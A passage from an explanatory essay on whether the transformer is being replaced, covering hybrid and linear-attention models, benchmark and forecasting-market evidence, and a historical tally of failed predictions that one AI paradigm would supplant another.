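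According to the blog essay *The Transformer Isn't Dead*, Titans handled more than 2 million tokens and beat transformers at finding a "needle in a haystack", a single fact planted in a long text. This test is fairly easy for a compressed memory, which has to keep only one unusual item. The models were also very small. *The Post-Transformer Era*, another blog essay, describes a long-term-memory model with about 1.3 billion parameters and treats the question of what to keep in memory as unsolved.

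### Text diffusion

Text diffusion addresses a different inefficiency. An ordinary LLM writes one token at a time, which leaves much of a graphics processor idle. A diffusion model roughly drafts a whole block of text, then revises it over several rounds. Researchers began trying this on a small scale in about 2022. In June 2026 Google released DiffusionGemma, an experimental open model with about 26 billion parameters that works on blocks of 256 tokens. Flennerhag claimed in *DiffusionGemma* that the model was up to four times as fast as ordinary generation, but still recommended the ordinary Gemma 4 for high-quality output.

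DiffusionGemma performs considerably worse than Gemma 4. AI Beat (2026) lists scores of 69.1 percent for DiffusionGemma and 88.3 percent for Gemma 4 on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, and 77.6 and 82.6 percent on MMLU Pro, a broad test of knowledge. Google built DiffusionGemma on Gemma 4's network and started from its trained weights, according to a summary of the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, so it isn't a rival to the transformer in the way Mamba is. If text diffusion became the standard method, it would replace writing from left to right but might still use transformers.

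### Recall from long texts

Models with fixed-size memories do worst when they have to retrieve an exact detail from far back in the text. Lindqvist and Orvieto measured this by training a transformer and four linear-attention models of about 340 million parameters each. All five had the same overall layout and trained on 15 billion tokens of web text.

On most new text, each linear model's loss was within 0.04 nats (units of prediction error) of the transformer's, a difference of about 4 percent in the probability given to the right token. The linear models did worse on rare words that had already occurred in the passage. When the first occurrence was at least 512 tokens back and the same token came before the word both times, their loss was 0.52 to 0.85 nats higher, so they typically gave the right token only 43 to 59 percent of the probability that the transformer gave it.

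Ordinary benchmarks can hide this. Lindqvist and Orvieto swapped the answers in documents that accompanied trivia questions, so that a model could get the new answer only from the document. When they asked the original question, the transformer gave the new answer 16.4 percent of the time and KDA 14.4 percent. When they instead prompted the models with the four words just before the answer in the document, the figures were 73.8 and 60.3 percent.

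Interference explains part of the weakness, because a fixed memory can't store every key separately, as full attention does. A fixed memory also has to discard details before it's clear which ones the model will need, while full attention can go back to the whole text once the question arrives.

The limit is higher than these results suggest. In tests on artificial key-value pairs, a memory of S numbers could retrieve about S/32 pairs. After a small correction for a larger vocabulary, that implied about 3,600 pairs for one layer of the size Lindqvist and Orvieto used in their language models. When they trained a single layer directly on this task, it retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 pairs.

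Ordinary training seems to leave much of the memory unused. Rare repeated pairs made up only 1.7 percent of the tokens in the web text, so training on it does little to improve a model's recall of them. Repeating sentences within the training passages and giving more weight to predictions that benefit from distant text closed the long-distance gap on these pairs, but made general prediction slightly worse. Weak recall therefore looks less like a fixed flaw of the architecture, at least at 340 million parameters and when the memory can hold what the text contains.

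### Hybrids

Most developers chose the simpler remedy of keeping a few full-attention layers for exact recall and reducing the computation in the rest. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that in such hybrids the linear layers construct the query that the full-attention layers use to search the text.

| Model | Developer | Year | Cheaper layers | Cheaper layers per full-attention layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
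| Granite 4.0-H 1B | IBM | 2025 | Mamba-2 | 9 |
| Kimi Linear | Moonshot | 2025 | KDA | 3 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | Alibaba | 2026 | Gated DeltaNet | 3 |
| Olmo Hybrid | Ai2 | 2026 | Gated DeltaNet | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 2026 | KDA | 2.9 |

The figures for Granite and Qwen come from *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026). NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models also mix Mamba layers with attention.

Olmo Hybrid gives the most informative comparison, because Ai2 built it as a close copy of its own 7-billion-parameter transformer, Olmo 3. In smaller experiments beforehand, hybrids with Gated DeltaNet predicted text best, followed by pure Gated DeltaNet, the transformer, hybrids with Mamba-2 and pure Mamba-2. The order stayed the same as the models grew. Pure Gated DeltaNet, which is entirely recurrent, beat the transformer on overall loss, but overall loss reveals little about recall. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid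 Models at the Token Level*, Ai2 work related to Li and Merrill (2026), reports that a pure recurrent model fell behind both the hybrid and the transformer on repeated tokens.

Interconnects estimates that the full-size hybrid was about twice as efficient to train. Some of that gain may come from better data, since Ai2 used an improved data mix from a larger Olmo model. After further training to follow instructions and reason, the hybrid did better than Olmo 3 on knowledge but worse on extended reasoning. Reinforcement learning also took more computing power with the hybrid than with the transformer because the software was immature, which eliminated the expected saving.

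At the largest scale, the only evidence is what developers report about their own models. Moonshot described its *Kimi Linear* as the first linear-attention hybrid to beat full attention in fair comparisons on both short and long texts. It later reported that K3 had about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2 (Kimi, 2026), but that figure includes the effects of changes to other parts of the network and to the training data.

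Moonshot has since gone further with K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released on 4 November 2026. According to *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, the model keeps the 69 linear layers and switches the other 24 to sparse attention, in which a small learned component picks up to 2,048 earlier positions for each query. In a text of a million tokens, each query in those 24 layers attends to at most about 0.2 percent of the text.

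### MiniMax's return to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax released one of the first very large hybrids, MiniMax-Text-01, in January 2025, but that October it released M2 with full attention in every layer. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explained the choice in a blog post, *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* Sun wrote that the hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the standard benchmarks of the day, but at larger scale it had clear deficits in multi-hop reasoning, where a model has to connect several separate facts. MiniMax then built new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up, but couldn't be sure that the tests would still predict real performance in a bigger model.

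Sun also complained about the software. In theory, linear attention starts to take less compute than full attention at a few thousand tokens, but it was more sensitive to rounding errors and lacked good support for prefix caching, which saves work when many requests begin with the same text.

MiniMax's published measurements come from a different kind of hybrid, whose sliding-window layers attend only to the most recent tokens. In *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), that hybrid matched full attention on general knowledge, mathematics, and retrieval from texts of 32,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, one retrieval score fell from 90 to 72. On a test of translation using material in the prompt, the score fell from 60 to 45. These losses are serious, but a hybrid trained from scratch might have done better. MiniMax had converted a model that started with full attention, and Sun thought that the patterns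 a model uses for retrieval form early in training and are hard to change later.

The only evidence on the linear hybrid is the verbal report, and that hybrid used an old type of linear layer. According to *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), the Lightning Attention that MiniMax used decays all stored information at a fixed rate. If a head keeps 99 percent of what it has stored at each token, less than 1 percent of any item is left after 500 tokens, however important the item was. KDA can adjust how fast it forgets based on the text.

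Scholak (2025), whose team was betting on hybrids, published *Trouble in LA LA Land* on 30 October in response to MiniMax's explanation, and had to update it the next day because Moonshot had published Kimi Linear. By July 2026 Moonshot had prefix caching working for K3, which dealt with at least one of Sun's objections. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that MiniMax's next model, M3, would use sparse attention instead of full attention.

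### The strongest closed models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest models as of December 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their architectures. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes Gemini 3 Pro as a mixture-of-experts transformer, which uses only some of its parts to process each token. But Google has since moved on to Gemini 4, and a company might well call a hybrid a transformer.

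In early 2026, Lambert put the chance that at least one of the three leading closed models used recurrent layers at about even, but stressed that this was a total guess. Kimi conceded that K3, the best openly documented hybrid, trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol when it was released, and both of those models now have newer versions. This gap doesn't show that hybrids are worse, because the companies also differ in computing power, data and later training.

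### Displacement or absorption

In Kimi K3, recurrent layers outnumber full-attention layers by almost three to one. *At the base, the architecture wars are over*, an essay on how companies buy AI, argues that Mamba and linear attention came back as components of the transformer rather than replacements for it, but "component" seems an odd word for something that makes up most of the layers.

The choice greatly changes the count. This section has covered five challengers: linear attention, state-space models, modern recurrent designs, memories that learn at run time, and text diffusion. The outcomes for the last three are still undecided.

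| Hybrids count as | Won | Absorbed | Open | Success rate without open cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Displacement | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 of 2 |

The number of challengers that have displaced the transformer is 0 of 1 or 1 of 1 if linear attention and state-space models are treated as one family, depending on whether hybrids count as a displacement. If they do, this is the fourth displacement since the late 1980s. Taking Kimi Linear as the decisive result, we get an incubation period of five years from 2020 and a takeover that is still unfinished after more than a year.

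For now, the transformer is better described as absorbing its challengers than as being replaced by them. Hybrid models keep most of its non-attention parts and its training methods, and *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that their long-range recall depends disproportionately on a few attention layers. This description could prove wrong, as it did for recurrent networks, which seemed to be absorbing attention until the transformer dropped recurrence in 2017. If someone trains a leading model with no attention layers, the hybrids of 2025 and 2026 will look like a step toward the transformer's replacement.

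### The Rush-Frankle wager

Two researchers have a public bet on whether a "Transformer-like model" will still have the best results on most language-processing benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Jonathan Frankle, then chief scientist at the AI company MosaicML, bet that it would, and Sasha Rush, then at Cornell Tech and Hugging Face, bet that it would not.

The bet does not define "Transformer-like", which mattered less when the alternatives were pure recurrent models. Commenters on *Is attention all you need?*, Manifold's play-money market on the bet, asked about difficult cases. One of them talked to Rush and reported that a mixture of experts counts as a transformer if the experts are transformers. Another asked about Jamba, an early hybrid of Mamba and attention, and got only another trader's opinion.

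The Manifold market *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* counts a model as a transformer only if attention layers do most of the mixing between tokens, and it counts linear attention as attention. Kimi K3 easily meets this requirement, but it would fail if linear attention counted as recurrence, because only 26 percent of its layers use full attention.

Forecasts on the bet differ widely from site to site. In May 2024, will_aldred and elifland posted a nearly identical question on the forecasting platform Metaculus, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks*. The table gives the probability of "yes" on various dates.

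| Date | Metaculus | Manifold |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 72% | – |
| February 2025 | 90% | – |
| August 2025 | 92% | 56% |
| October–November 2025 | 98% | – |
| April 2026 | – | 64% |

News can't explain the gap between Metaculus and Manifold, since the two sites were 36 points apart in the same month, August 2025. Nor can the wording, because Manifold asks about a "Transformer-like model", which is broader than Metaculus's "transformer models" and should make Manifold's figure higher, not lower.

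Thin trading probably explains part of the low price. Anyone sure of a "yes" in April 2026 could have made a 56 percent profit by January, but the market used play money, and only about 25,000 units had been traded in total. Uncertainty over how the market's creator would treat hybrids may also have held the price down. Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* resolves to "no" only for an architecture at least as different from transformers as transformers are from recurrent networks, and it stood at 97 percent in December 2025. But that market had just weeks left to run, so the two prices aren't directly comparable. The Metaculus figure is also limited, because only 19 people contributed to it.

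If hybrids count as transformer-like, Frankle is almost certain to win his bet with Rush. If they don't, the result depends on the architectures of the leading closed models, which Rush and Frankle may have no way to find out.

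## How often did predicted replacements fail to arrive?

Three of the best-known predictions that one AI paradigm would replace another had deadlines before 2020, and all three failed. Three more are still open, with deadlines between the end of 2027 and January 2030.

A prediction counts only if the forecaster said that a leading approach would lose its place and gave a date or a decade. It came true if the approach lost its place by the last date given and any successor the forecaster named took over. It came late if this happened after that date. It failed if that date has passed and this still hasn't happened, and it is open if that date is after 5 December 2026.

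### The Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year project to build "fifth-generation" computers. Ordinary computers of the time carried out one instruction after another. The new machines were meant to draw many logical inferences at once from stored facts and rules, and to let people talk to them in everyday language. The planners expected such computers to come into general use in the 1990s.

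Engineers on the fifth-generation computer project built parallel inference machines, some with hundreds of processors, and a logic programming language to run on them. But the machines had few practical uses, and cheap general-purpose computers kept getting faster. A Wikipedia list of setbacks in AI, which Church reproduced in 2011, includes the "quiet disappearance of the fifth-generation computer project's original goals".

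The prediction failed, but it differs from the others on the list. Rule-based reasoning was already the dominant approach in AI in 1982, so what was supposed to be replaced was the conventional computer.

### The Jackel-Vapnik bets

In 1995, Vapnik made two bets about neural networks with Larry Jackel, who headed a research group at Bell Labs. Hinton described both in a 2012 lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*. Jackel bet that by 2000 there would be a theoretical explanation of why big neural networks worked well on large datasets. Vapnik bet that there wouldn't, on the condition that he would also win if he found the explanation himself. In the second bet, Vapnik predicted that by 2005 nobody would be using big networks of that kind.

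Hinton thought both men were wrong. In his view, the networks were held back by computers that were thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets that were hundreds of times too small, not by a lack of theory or any basic flaw. Only Vapnik's bet about 2005 was that an approach would disappear, so only his counts here.

Vapnik was closer to winning than the outcome of the bet suggests. According to Hinton, most serious machine-learning researchers had given up on backpropagation by the late 1990s. Another researcher recalls in *neural nets* that the networks virtually disappeared from the proceedings of the main neural-network conference. However, psychologists still used them as models of the mind, and companies used them to detect credit card fraud. If Vapnik had bet that most researchers would abandon neural networks, instead of that nobody would use them, he could probably have won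 the dinner in 2005, seven years before the ImageNet result.

### Church's pendulum

In 2011, Church described the study of language as swinging every couple of decades between empiricism (learning from data) and rationalism (relying on rules and structure). He listed empiricism in the 1950s, rationalism in the 1970s, empiricism again in the 1990s, and "A Return to Rationalism?" in the 2010s.

Church's reason was that researchers had already picked the "low hanging fruit". The statistical models of the time mostly used short runs of words, so they missed connections between words further apart. In "The man who said that the keys were missing is arriving today", the verb "is" belongs to "man", eight words back. A trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, so it misses this connection, which a grammar handles easily. Church expected the next generation to need tools like grammars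 once it had used up the easier patterns.

He admitted that the historical argument was weak, since he had drawn the pendulum's curve to make a point and hadn't fitted it to data. One of his reviewers also noticed that a regular swing implied a rationalist peak in the 1930s, when both camps were prominent.

Deep learning arrived instead, and the "tsunami" reached the main language-processing conferences in 2015, according to Nautilus' *Last Words* (2017). Church and Liberman's 2021 paper listed the 2010s as another empiricist period, this time with deep networks. It also replaced the metaphor of a pendulum with that of a herd migrating with the seasons. Liberman later wrote in *Phil Resnik's ACL keynote* that logic and probability had both become less prominent as deep networks rose.

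Church was right that the dominant methods were too limited by their reliance on short runs of words. The field did abandon those methods, but it replaced them with networks that learned from data how words connect over longer distances. If Church was making a prediction, it therefore failed. Writing with Hestness in 2019, Church called it "not exactly a prediction, but more of a plea for inclusiveness".

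### The study of 16,625 abstracts

*We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (Hao, 2019), an MIT Technology Review article, tracked how often certain words appeared in every abstract in the AI section of the arXiv preprint server up to November 2018. Of the 100 most common words, "logic", "constraint" and "rule" were among those that declined most, while "data", "network" and "performance" were among those that grew most. Mentions of neural networks rose from the early 2010s, and mentions of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, rose a few years later.

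Hao then put these trends into a longer pattern in which a different technique reigned in each decade:

- neural networks in the late 1950s and the 1960s
- symbolic approaches in the 1970s
- knowledge-based systems in the 1980s
- Bayesian networks in the 1990s
- support vector machines in the 2000s
- neural networks again in the 2010s

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told her that the 2020s should be no different, so she suggested that "the era of deep learning may soon come to an end".

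The abstracts support much less than this. They start in 1993, so they contain no evidence about the first three reigns. For the 1990s and 2000s, Hao describes "steady competition" between neural networks, Bayesian networks, support vector machines and other methods, which does not sound like two successive reigns. The ten-year pattern has also failed to hold since then. If deep learning took over in 2012, it should have been replaced by about 2022, but in late 2026 every leading model is still a deep network.

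The prediction was for "soon", with no specific date. Since the argument was about the 2020s, the fair deadline is the end of 2029, and the prediction can't be judged yet.

### Brooks's "next big thing"

Hao's article fulfilled a prediction by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. In a table of dated predictions published on 1 January 2018, Brooks wrote that the popular press would start running stories by 2020 that deep learning was over. He also predicted the "emergence of the generally agreed upon 'next big thing' in AI beyond deep learning" no earlier than 2023 and by 2027, and added that somebody was already working on it and had published papers.

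A commenter whom Brooks addressed as Yann objected that deep learning was like the heat engine, not the steam engine, because one kind of engine may disappear but the general idea stays. Brooks replied that he didn't expect deep learning to go away. He meant that the hype around it would burst and a new "poster child" would take its place. People would recognise the new one because applicants to the top graduate schools would mention it more often than deep learning. Four years later, in a passage that New Savanna (2022) reproduces, he described the coming event as something "to replace Deep Learning" as the hot topic.

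Rodney Brooks was unimpressed with ChatGPT in January 2023, two months after its release. Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions, Makes New Ones on Crypto, Metaverse, Robots* (2023) quotes him as writing that people were "completely misjudging some new AI demo". He then thought the next big thing might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with rules. A year later he decided it was clearly LLMs, which had become the centre of attention in 2023. The key paper, on the transformer, dated from 2017. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) still counts his forecast of a next big thing as correct, though he admits that he had no idea it would be LLMs and was lucky with the date.

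Brooks's forecast came true as a prediction about fashion, but LLMs did not replace deep learning, because they are deep networks themselves, as he points out in the same scorecard. The forecast therefore remains open as a prediction of a replacement until the end of 2027. Brooks doesn't seem to expect one by then. He more recently predicted that by 2036 there will be several candidates to succeed today's artificial neurons but no clear winner. He thinks the incentive to find a successor is strong, since training a leading model costs billions of dollars, but that moving from a laboratory demonstration to a method that works at scale takes much longer than people assume.

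### LeCun's three to five years

In January 2025, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, predicted that the LLM paradigm would last another three to five years. He said of LLMs that within five years "nobody in their right mind would use them anymore", at least as the central component of an AI system. His wording closely resembles that of Vapnik's 1995 bet, which LeCun signed as a witness.

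He objects that predicting text is a poor way to learn how the physical world works. An LLM predicts the next word, and some video models predict every pixel of the next frame. His proposed alternative, JEPA (Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture), compresses what it observes into an abstract description and predicts only that. For a video of a falling cup, it could leave out the pattern on the tablecloth and predict that the cup will hit the floor. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that a robot using one version of JEPA moved objects it had not encountered before.

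LeCun has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which raised over $1 billion. World models in general, systems that learn to predict what happens in an environment, are still immature. Oliver Cameron, who runs a company that builds them, told the publication Transformer that they were "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", comparing them to OpenAI's 2019 language model. They also need far more data, ideally first-person video of everyday tasks, which is much scarcer than text.

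Almost two years into LeCun's five-year prediction, the strongest general-purpose systems are still LLMs. The prediction runs until January 2030, and its wording may make it hard to judge then. If the leading systems combine an LLM with a world model, people will disagree about which is the central component.

### Programmes from brain research

Researchers who borrow ideas from the brain have seldom set deadlines, so most of their programmes can't be included in the count. Their results are still relevant, because none of these programmes failed to take over for lack of new ideas about the brain.

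Jeff Hawkins, the founder of the handheld-computer company Palm, argued in *On Intelligence* (2004) that the whole neocortex, the brain's outer layer, runs one algorithm that constantly predicts its own input. He also argued that a machine would have to work similarly to be truly intelligent, and in 2005 he co-founded Numenta to build one. Its software learned to recognise sequences and detected anomalies in data streams such as server readings. But by 2023 Numenta was selling a way to run transformers faster on ordinary processors. A non-profit runs an open-source research project based on Hawkins's later theory, in which thousands of small columns of cortex each learn a model of an object and then vote, but no leading AI system uses the theory.

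Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, spoke about building an artificial human brain at a TED conference in July 2009 and said "we can do it in 10 years". In 2015 his team published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat, while a human brain has nearly three million times as many. The European Union funded the Human Brain Project, which grew out of his plans, but hundreds of neuroscientists protested against its direction and he lost control of it. The project ended in 2023, having produced detailed brain atlases and shared research software but no simulated human brain. Markram's own Blue Brain Project closed at the end of 2024. His prediction clearly failed, but he had not predicted that a simulated brain would replace mainstream AI.

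Vicarious, a company co-founded by Hawkins's former colleague Dileep George, had the most striking early result. In 2017 it published the recursive cortical network, a vision system modelled partly on the visual cortex. The system treats an object's outline and surface separately, and can work out which parts of one letter are hidden behind another. It solved two-thirds of the distorted-text puzzles in reCAPTCHA, a test that websites used to keep out bots. On a separate test of reading text in photographs, it beat a deep network trained on about 300 times as much data. But the system never spread to general image recognition. Alphabet bought Vicarious in 2022 and divided its staff between a robotics company and DeepMind.

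Hinton had doubts of his own about deep learning. In 2017 he told Axios that he was suspicious of backpropagation, and Briggs, in *What Neural Nets Really Are*, quotes his advice: "throw it all away and start again". That autumn, he and two colleagues at Google published a version of his capsule networks. A capsule is a group of units that outputs a vector, a list of numbers, for one object or part. The vector's direction describes features such as position and tilt, and its length is the probability that the object is there. To keep the length below 1, the network rescales the summed input s:

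v = ( |s|² / (1 + |s|²) ) · ( s / |s| )

Suppose an "eye" capsule and a "mouth" capsule each predict where the face is, and each prediction counts for half. If both predict (2, 0), their weighted sum is (2, 0) and the output has length 0.8. If one predicts (2, 0) and the other (−2, 0), they cancel and the output is 0. The network therefore detects a face only when the parts are arranged correctly, whereas an ordinary convolutional network can classify a jumble of facial features as a face.

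Capsules had an error rate of only 0.25 percent on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, their error rate was 10.6 percent, when the best convolutional networks were at about 3 percent. Nobody has made capsules competitive on large images, and in 2026 they appear mainly in research papers. Hinton had asked for a fresh start, but he and his colleagues still trained capsules by backpropagation.

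Neuromorphic chips copy the brain's hardware more than its learning methods. Their artificial neurons add up incoming signals and send a brief pulse only when the total passes a threshold, so an inactive neuron uses very little power. IBM's TrueNorth (2014) had a million neurons and used less than a tenth of a watt. Intel's Hala Point (2024) has 1.15 billion neurons. These chips do well in research and in small, low-power sensors, but developers still train LLMs on graphics processors and similar chips.

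### The brain-inspired method that won

Neural networks also began by borrowing from the brain, so these disappointments are not a strong case against doing so. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, which adjusted the strength of its connections with experience. Transformer quotes a New York Times prediction that the machine would one day "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

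The best-known objection came from Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert in 1969. A simple perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total is above a threshold. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "yes" when exactly one of them is 1. With weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold t, it needs

w₁ > t, w₂ > t, 0 ≤ t and w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

The first two conditions give w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t isn't negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights works. Adding a layer solves the problem. One unit detects "at least one", another detects "both", and a third outputs "yes" when the first is on and the second is off.

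Many people took the result as proof that neural networks in general were useless. Hinton told Communications of the ACM that others "thought I was just completely crazy" to work on them. After backpropagation made layered networks practical to train, Papert conceded in The Scientist's *Of Great God Cybernetics And His Fair-Haired Child* that neural networks had replaced AI as computer science's favourite. That judgment was also premature, because researchers dropped neural networks again in the 1990s.

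Anyone judging brain-inspired AI in 1975 or 2005 would have called it a failure, but by 2015 they would have had to call it a success. Cortical columns or capsules could also succeed after being judged failures.

Still, neural networks copy the brain only loosely. Brooks says that today's networks use a model of the neuron from between 1943 and 1960, which he calls extraordinarily primitive by the standards of current neuroscience. Sometimes machine learning has found an idea before neuroscience did. Rich Sutton and Andrew Barto worked out a method of reinforcement learning in the 1980s, years before anyone realised that the brain's dopamine system uses the same algorithm. So the success of neural networks is good evidence that a rough idea from the brain can prove useful after decades, but weaker evidence that a closer copy would do better.

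### The tally

| Forecaster | Made | Deadline | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's trade ministry | 1982 | 1990s | Parallel logic machines in general use | Failed |
| Vapnik | 1995 | 2005 | Nobody still using neural networks like those of 1995 | Failed |
| Church | 2011 | 2010s | "A Return to Rationalism?" | Failed |
| Brooks | 2018 | 2027 | A "next big thing" beyond deep learning | Open |
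| Hao, after Domingos | 2019 | 2020s | The end of "the era of deep learning" | Open |
| LeCun | 2025 | January 2030 | LLMs no longer the central component | Open |

None of the three closed predictions came true, even late. Depending on how the three open ones turn out, between 0 and 3 of the 6 will have come true. Counting the wager on transformers discussed earlier would add a fourth open case, which closes in four weeks.

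Reasonable changes to the rule alter the result. If we accept Brooks's own scoring, the predicted replacement arrived in 1 of 4 closed cases. Excluding Church, who said he was making a plea, leaves 0 of 2, and also excluding the Fifth Generation project, because it was about computers, leaves 0 of 1. Adding Markram's simulated brain to the original cases instead gives 0 of 4.

### The missing denominator

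Nobody has a complete list of attempts in AI, so we can't calculate a success rate. The predictions above are on record because they were unusual in having a government budget, a dinner bet or a famous name attached. For each of them, researchers have published many papers that modestly proposed a better kind of network or learning rule, and most of these proposals were forgotten without anyone announcing that they had failed.

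Suppose researchers proposed 100 replacements for the incumbent paradigm and 5 succeeded, a success rate of 5 percent. A historian who wrote up all 5 successes and the 5 most interesting failures would get a rate of 50 percent, while a sceptic who collected 10 famous failed predictions would get 0 percent. Neither could calculate the true rate from their list.

Companies also change their labels. Alexandre LeBrun, the chief executive of AMI Labs, predicted in March 2026 that within six months "every company will call itself a world model to raise funding". If he was right, a count of such companies would include many that had changed only their marketing, and their failures would count against a method they had never really tried.

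The successes are missing from the list because hardly anyone predicted them. Neural networks were a backwater in 2008, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. Domingos told Hao that if someone had predicted in 2011 that deep learning would soon be front-page news, people would have said, "Wow, you're smoking something really strong." Hinton and a few others kept working on neural networks throughout, but their work wasn't a dated forecast, so it isn't in the table either.

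It is easy to confuse how often public predictions of a replacement come true with how often replacements happen. All three closed predictions failed, yet the field changed its dominant approach three times in roughly the same period. The forecasters' poor record is therefore a reason to distrust the next announcement, but not to think the incumbent is safe.

Defenders of the incumbent paradigm have also made predictions that failed. Herbert Simon, a founder of the symbolic approach, wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to take over every human function in organisations in "much less than twenty-five years". Church quotes this as typical of the optimism that preceded AI's funding collapses. Determining whether predictions of replacement do worse than other dated predictions about AI would require a similar list of predictions by defenders of the incumbent.

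Writing forecasts down in advance keeps the failed ones from being left out of the count. Brooks did this with his own forecasts in 2018 and has graded them in public every year. In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he finished judging all those dated before 2030. But he grades himself, and many of his forecasts say only that something won't happen before a certain year, so they count as correct even if it never happens. Only one of them is about a successor to deep learning. Measuring the success rate of proposed replacements would require following every paper from a given year that proposed to replace the incumbent, including the obscure ones, for a few decades.

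## Why were some replacements fast and others slow?

Replacements were fast where competing methods were measured on a shared test and the new method could reuse the old one's data. These conditions don't explain why convolutional networks took 23 years to produce their decisive result. A shortage of data or computing power explains the long delays better, though it doesn't fit every case.

The table lists the dates for all three changes. Product lag is the time from the decisive result to the first use in a major product. Most of the product lag entries are blank because companies seldom disclose which methods their products use.

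| Change | Field | Incubation | Takeover time | Product lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules to statistics | Speech recognition | 0–2 years | 13–15 years at most | – |
| Rules to statistics | Computational linguistics | 12 years | 7 years | – |
| Rules to statistics | Translation, at Google | 17 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| Older learning methods to deep networks | Image recognition | 23 years | 1 year | – |
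| Older learning methods to deep networks | Speech recognition | About 21 years | More than 1 year | – |
| Older learning methods to deep networks | Translation | 3 years | 1 year | Under 1 year |
| Older learning methods to deep networks | Tables of data | 3 years | About 1 year | – |
| Recurrent networks to transformers | Translation | Under 1 year | 1 year | 3 years |
| Recurrent networks to transformers | Language understanding | Under 1 year | About 1 year | 1 year |
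| Recurrent networks to transformers | Speech recognition | About 1 year | More than 1 year | – |

Product lags don't shrink the way takeover times seem to. Google Translate's lag fell from one year to almost none, then rose to three years, partly because the recurrent decoder ran faster than the transformer decoder.

### Machine translation

Speech recognition and translation both went through all three changes, but the dates for translation are clearer. In translation, the changes took 19 years, 4 years and 1 year from first publication to majority.

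The first figure is the least certain, because historians of the field disagree about when rules stopped being dominant. *On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (2020) dates the change to the end of the 1980s, while a survey, *Neural Machine Translation* (2020), dates it to the 2000s. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) calls statistical translation dominant "for decades", although Google had used it for most languages for only nine years. Part of the disagreement is about whether to date the change by research or by products.

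The change to neural translation shows how suddenly a new method can overtake an old one. Sennrich (2016), in *Neural Machine Translation*, compared the BLEU scores of systems from several years on the same English-to-German test. The comparison included syntax-based systems, which are statistical systems that also use grammatical structure.

| System | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
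| Phrase-based | 20.3 | 20.9 | 20.8 | 21.5 |
| Syntax-based | 19.4 | 20.2 | 22.0 | 22.1 |
| Neural | – | – | 18.9 | 24.7 |

The neural score rose by 5.8 points in one year, while the phrase-based score rose by 1.2 in three. Some of the neural gain may be due to a change of team, since the 2015 neural system came from Montreal and the others from Edinburgh. Still, a group that chose its method by the 2015 scores would have rejected the neural one and been about three points behind a year later.

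Sennrich's timeline in *NMT* lists two improvements from 2015 that probably helped neural translation replace statistical systems. One was splitting rare words into smaller pieces, and the other was training on text in a single language as well as on translated pairs. Statistical systems had always used single-language text in their language models, so the second improvement removed one of their advantages.

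### Data and computing power

In 2016 the physicist and computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross argued that AI breakthroughs may be delayed more by a lack of datasets than by a lack of algorithms. His Edge essay, *Datasets Over Algorithms*, compares the ages of the key algorithm and the key dataset at the time of six well-known advances.

| Advance | Year | Algorithm and its age | Dataset and its age |
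|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 1994 | Hidden Markov model, 10 years | Spoken newspaper articles and other texts, 3 years |
| Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov | 1997 | NegaScout search, 14 years | 700,000 grandmaster games, 6 years |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation | 2005 | Statistical translation, 17 years | Web and news text, under 1 year |
| IBM Watson's victory on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | 2011 | Mixture of experts, 20 years | Wikipedia and similar sources, 1 year |
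| GoogLeNet's image recognition | 2014 | Convolutional network, 25 years | ImageNet, 4 years |
| DeepMind's Atari player | 2015 | Q-learning, 23 years | A collection of Atari games, 2 years |

Wissner-Gross reviewed prominent AI advances and found that, when each occurred, the algorithm behind it was on average about 18 years old and the dataset less than 3. He suggests that many useful algorithms have already been published but lack the right data.

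The comparison is weaker than the averages make it look. All six cases are successes, so it leaves out every large dataset that led to nothing. It also dates the algorithms from an early version and some of the datasets from their latest update. Wikipedia started in 2001, so part of Watson's data was ten years old by the standard used for algorithms. If GoogLeNet's method is dated from AlexNet instead of from 1989, it was two years old, younger than ImageNet.

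The speech example is doubtful for another reason. Wissner-Gross describes the 1994 result as human-level recognition of spontaneous speech, but in 2011 hidden Markov systems still got about a quarter of the words in phone calls wrong.

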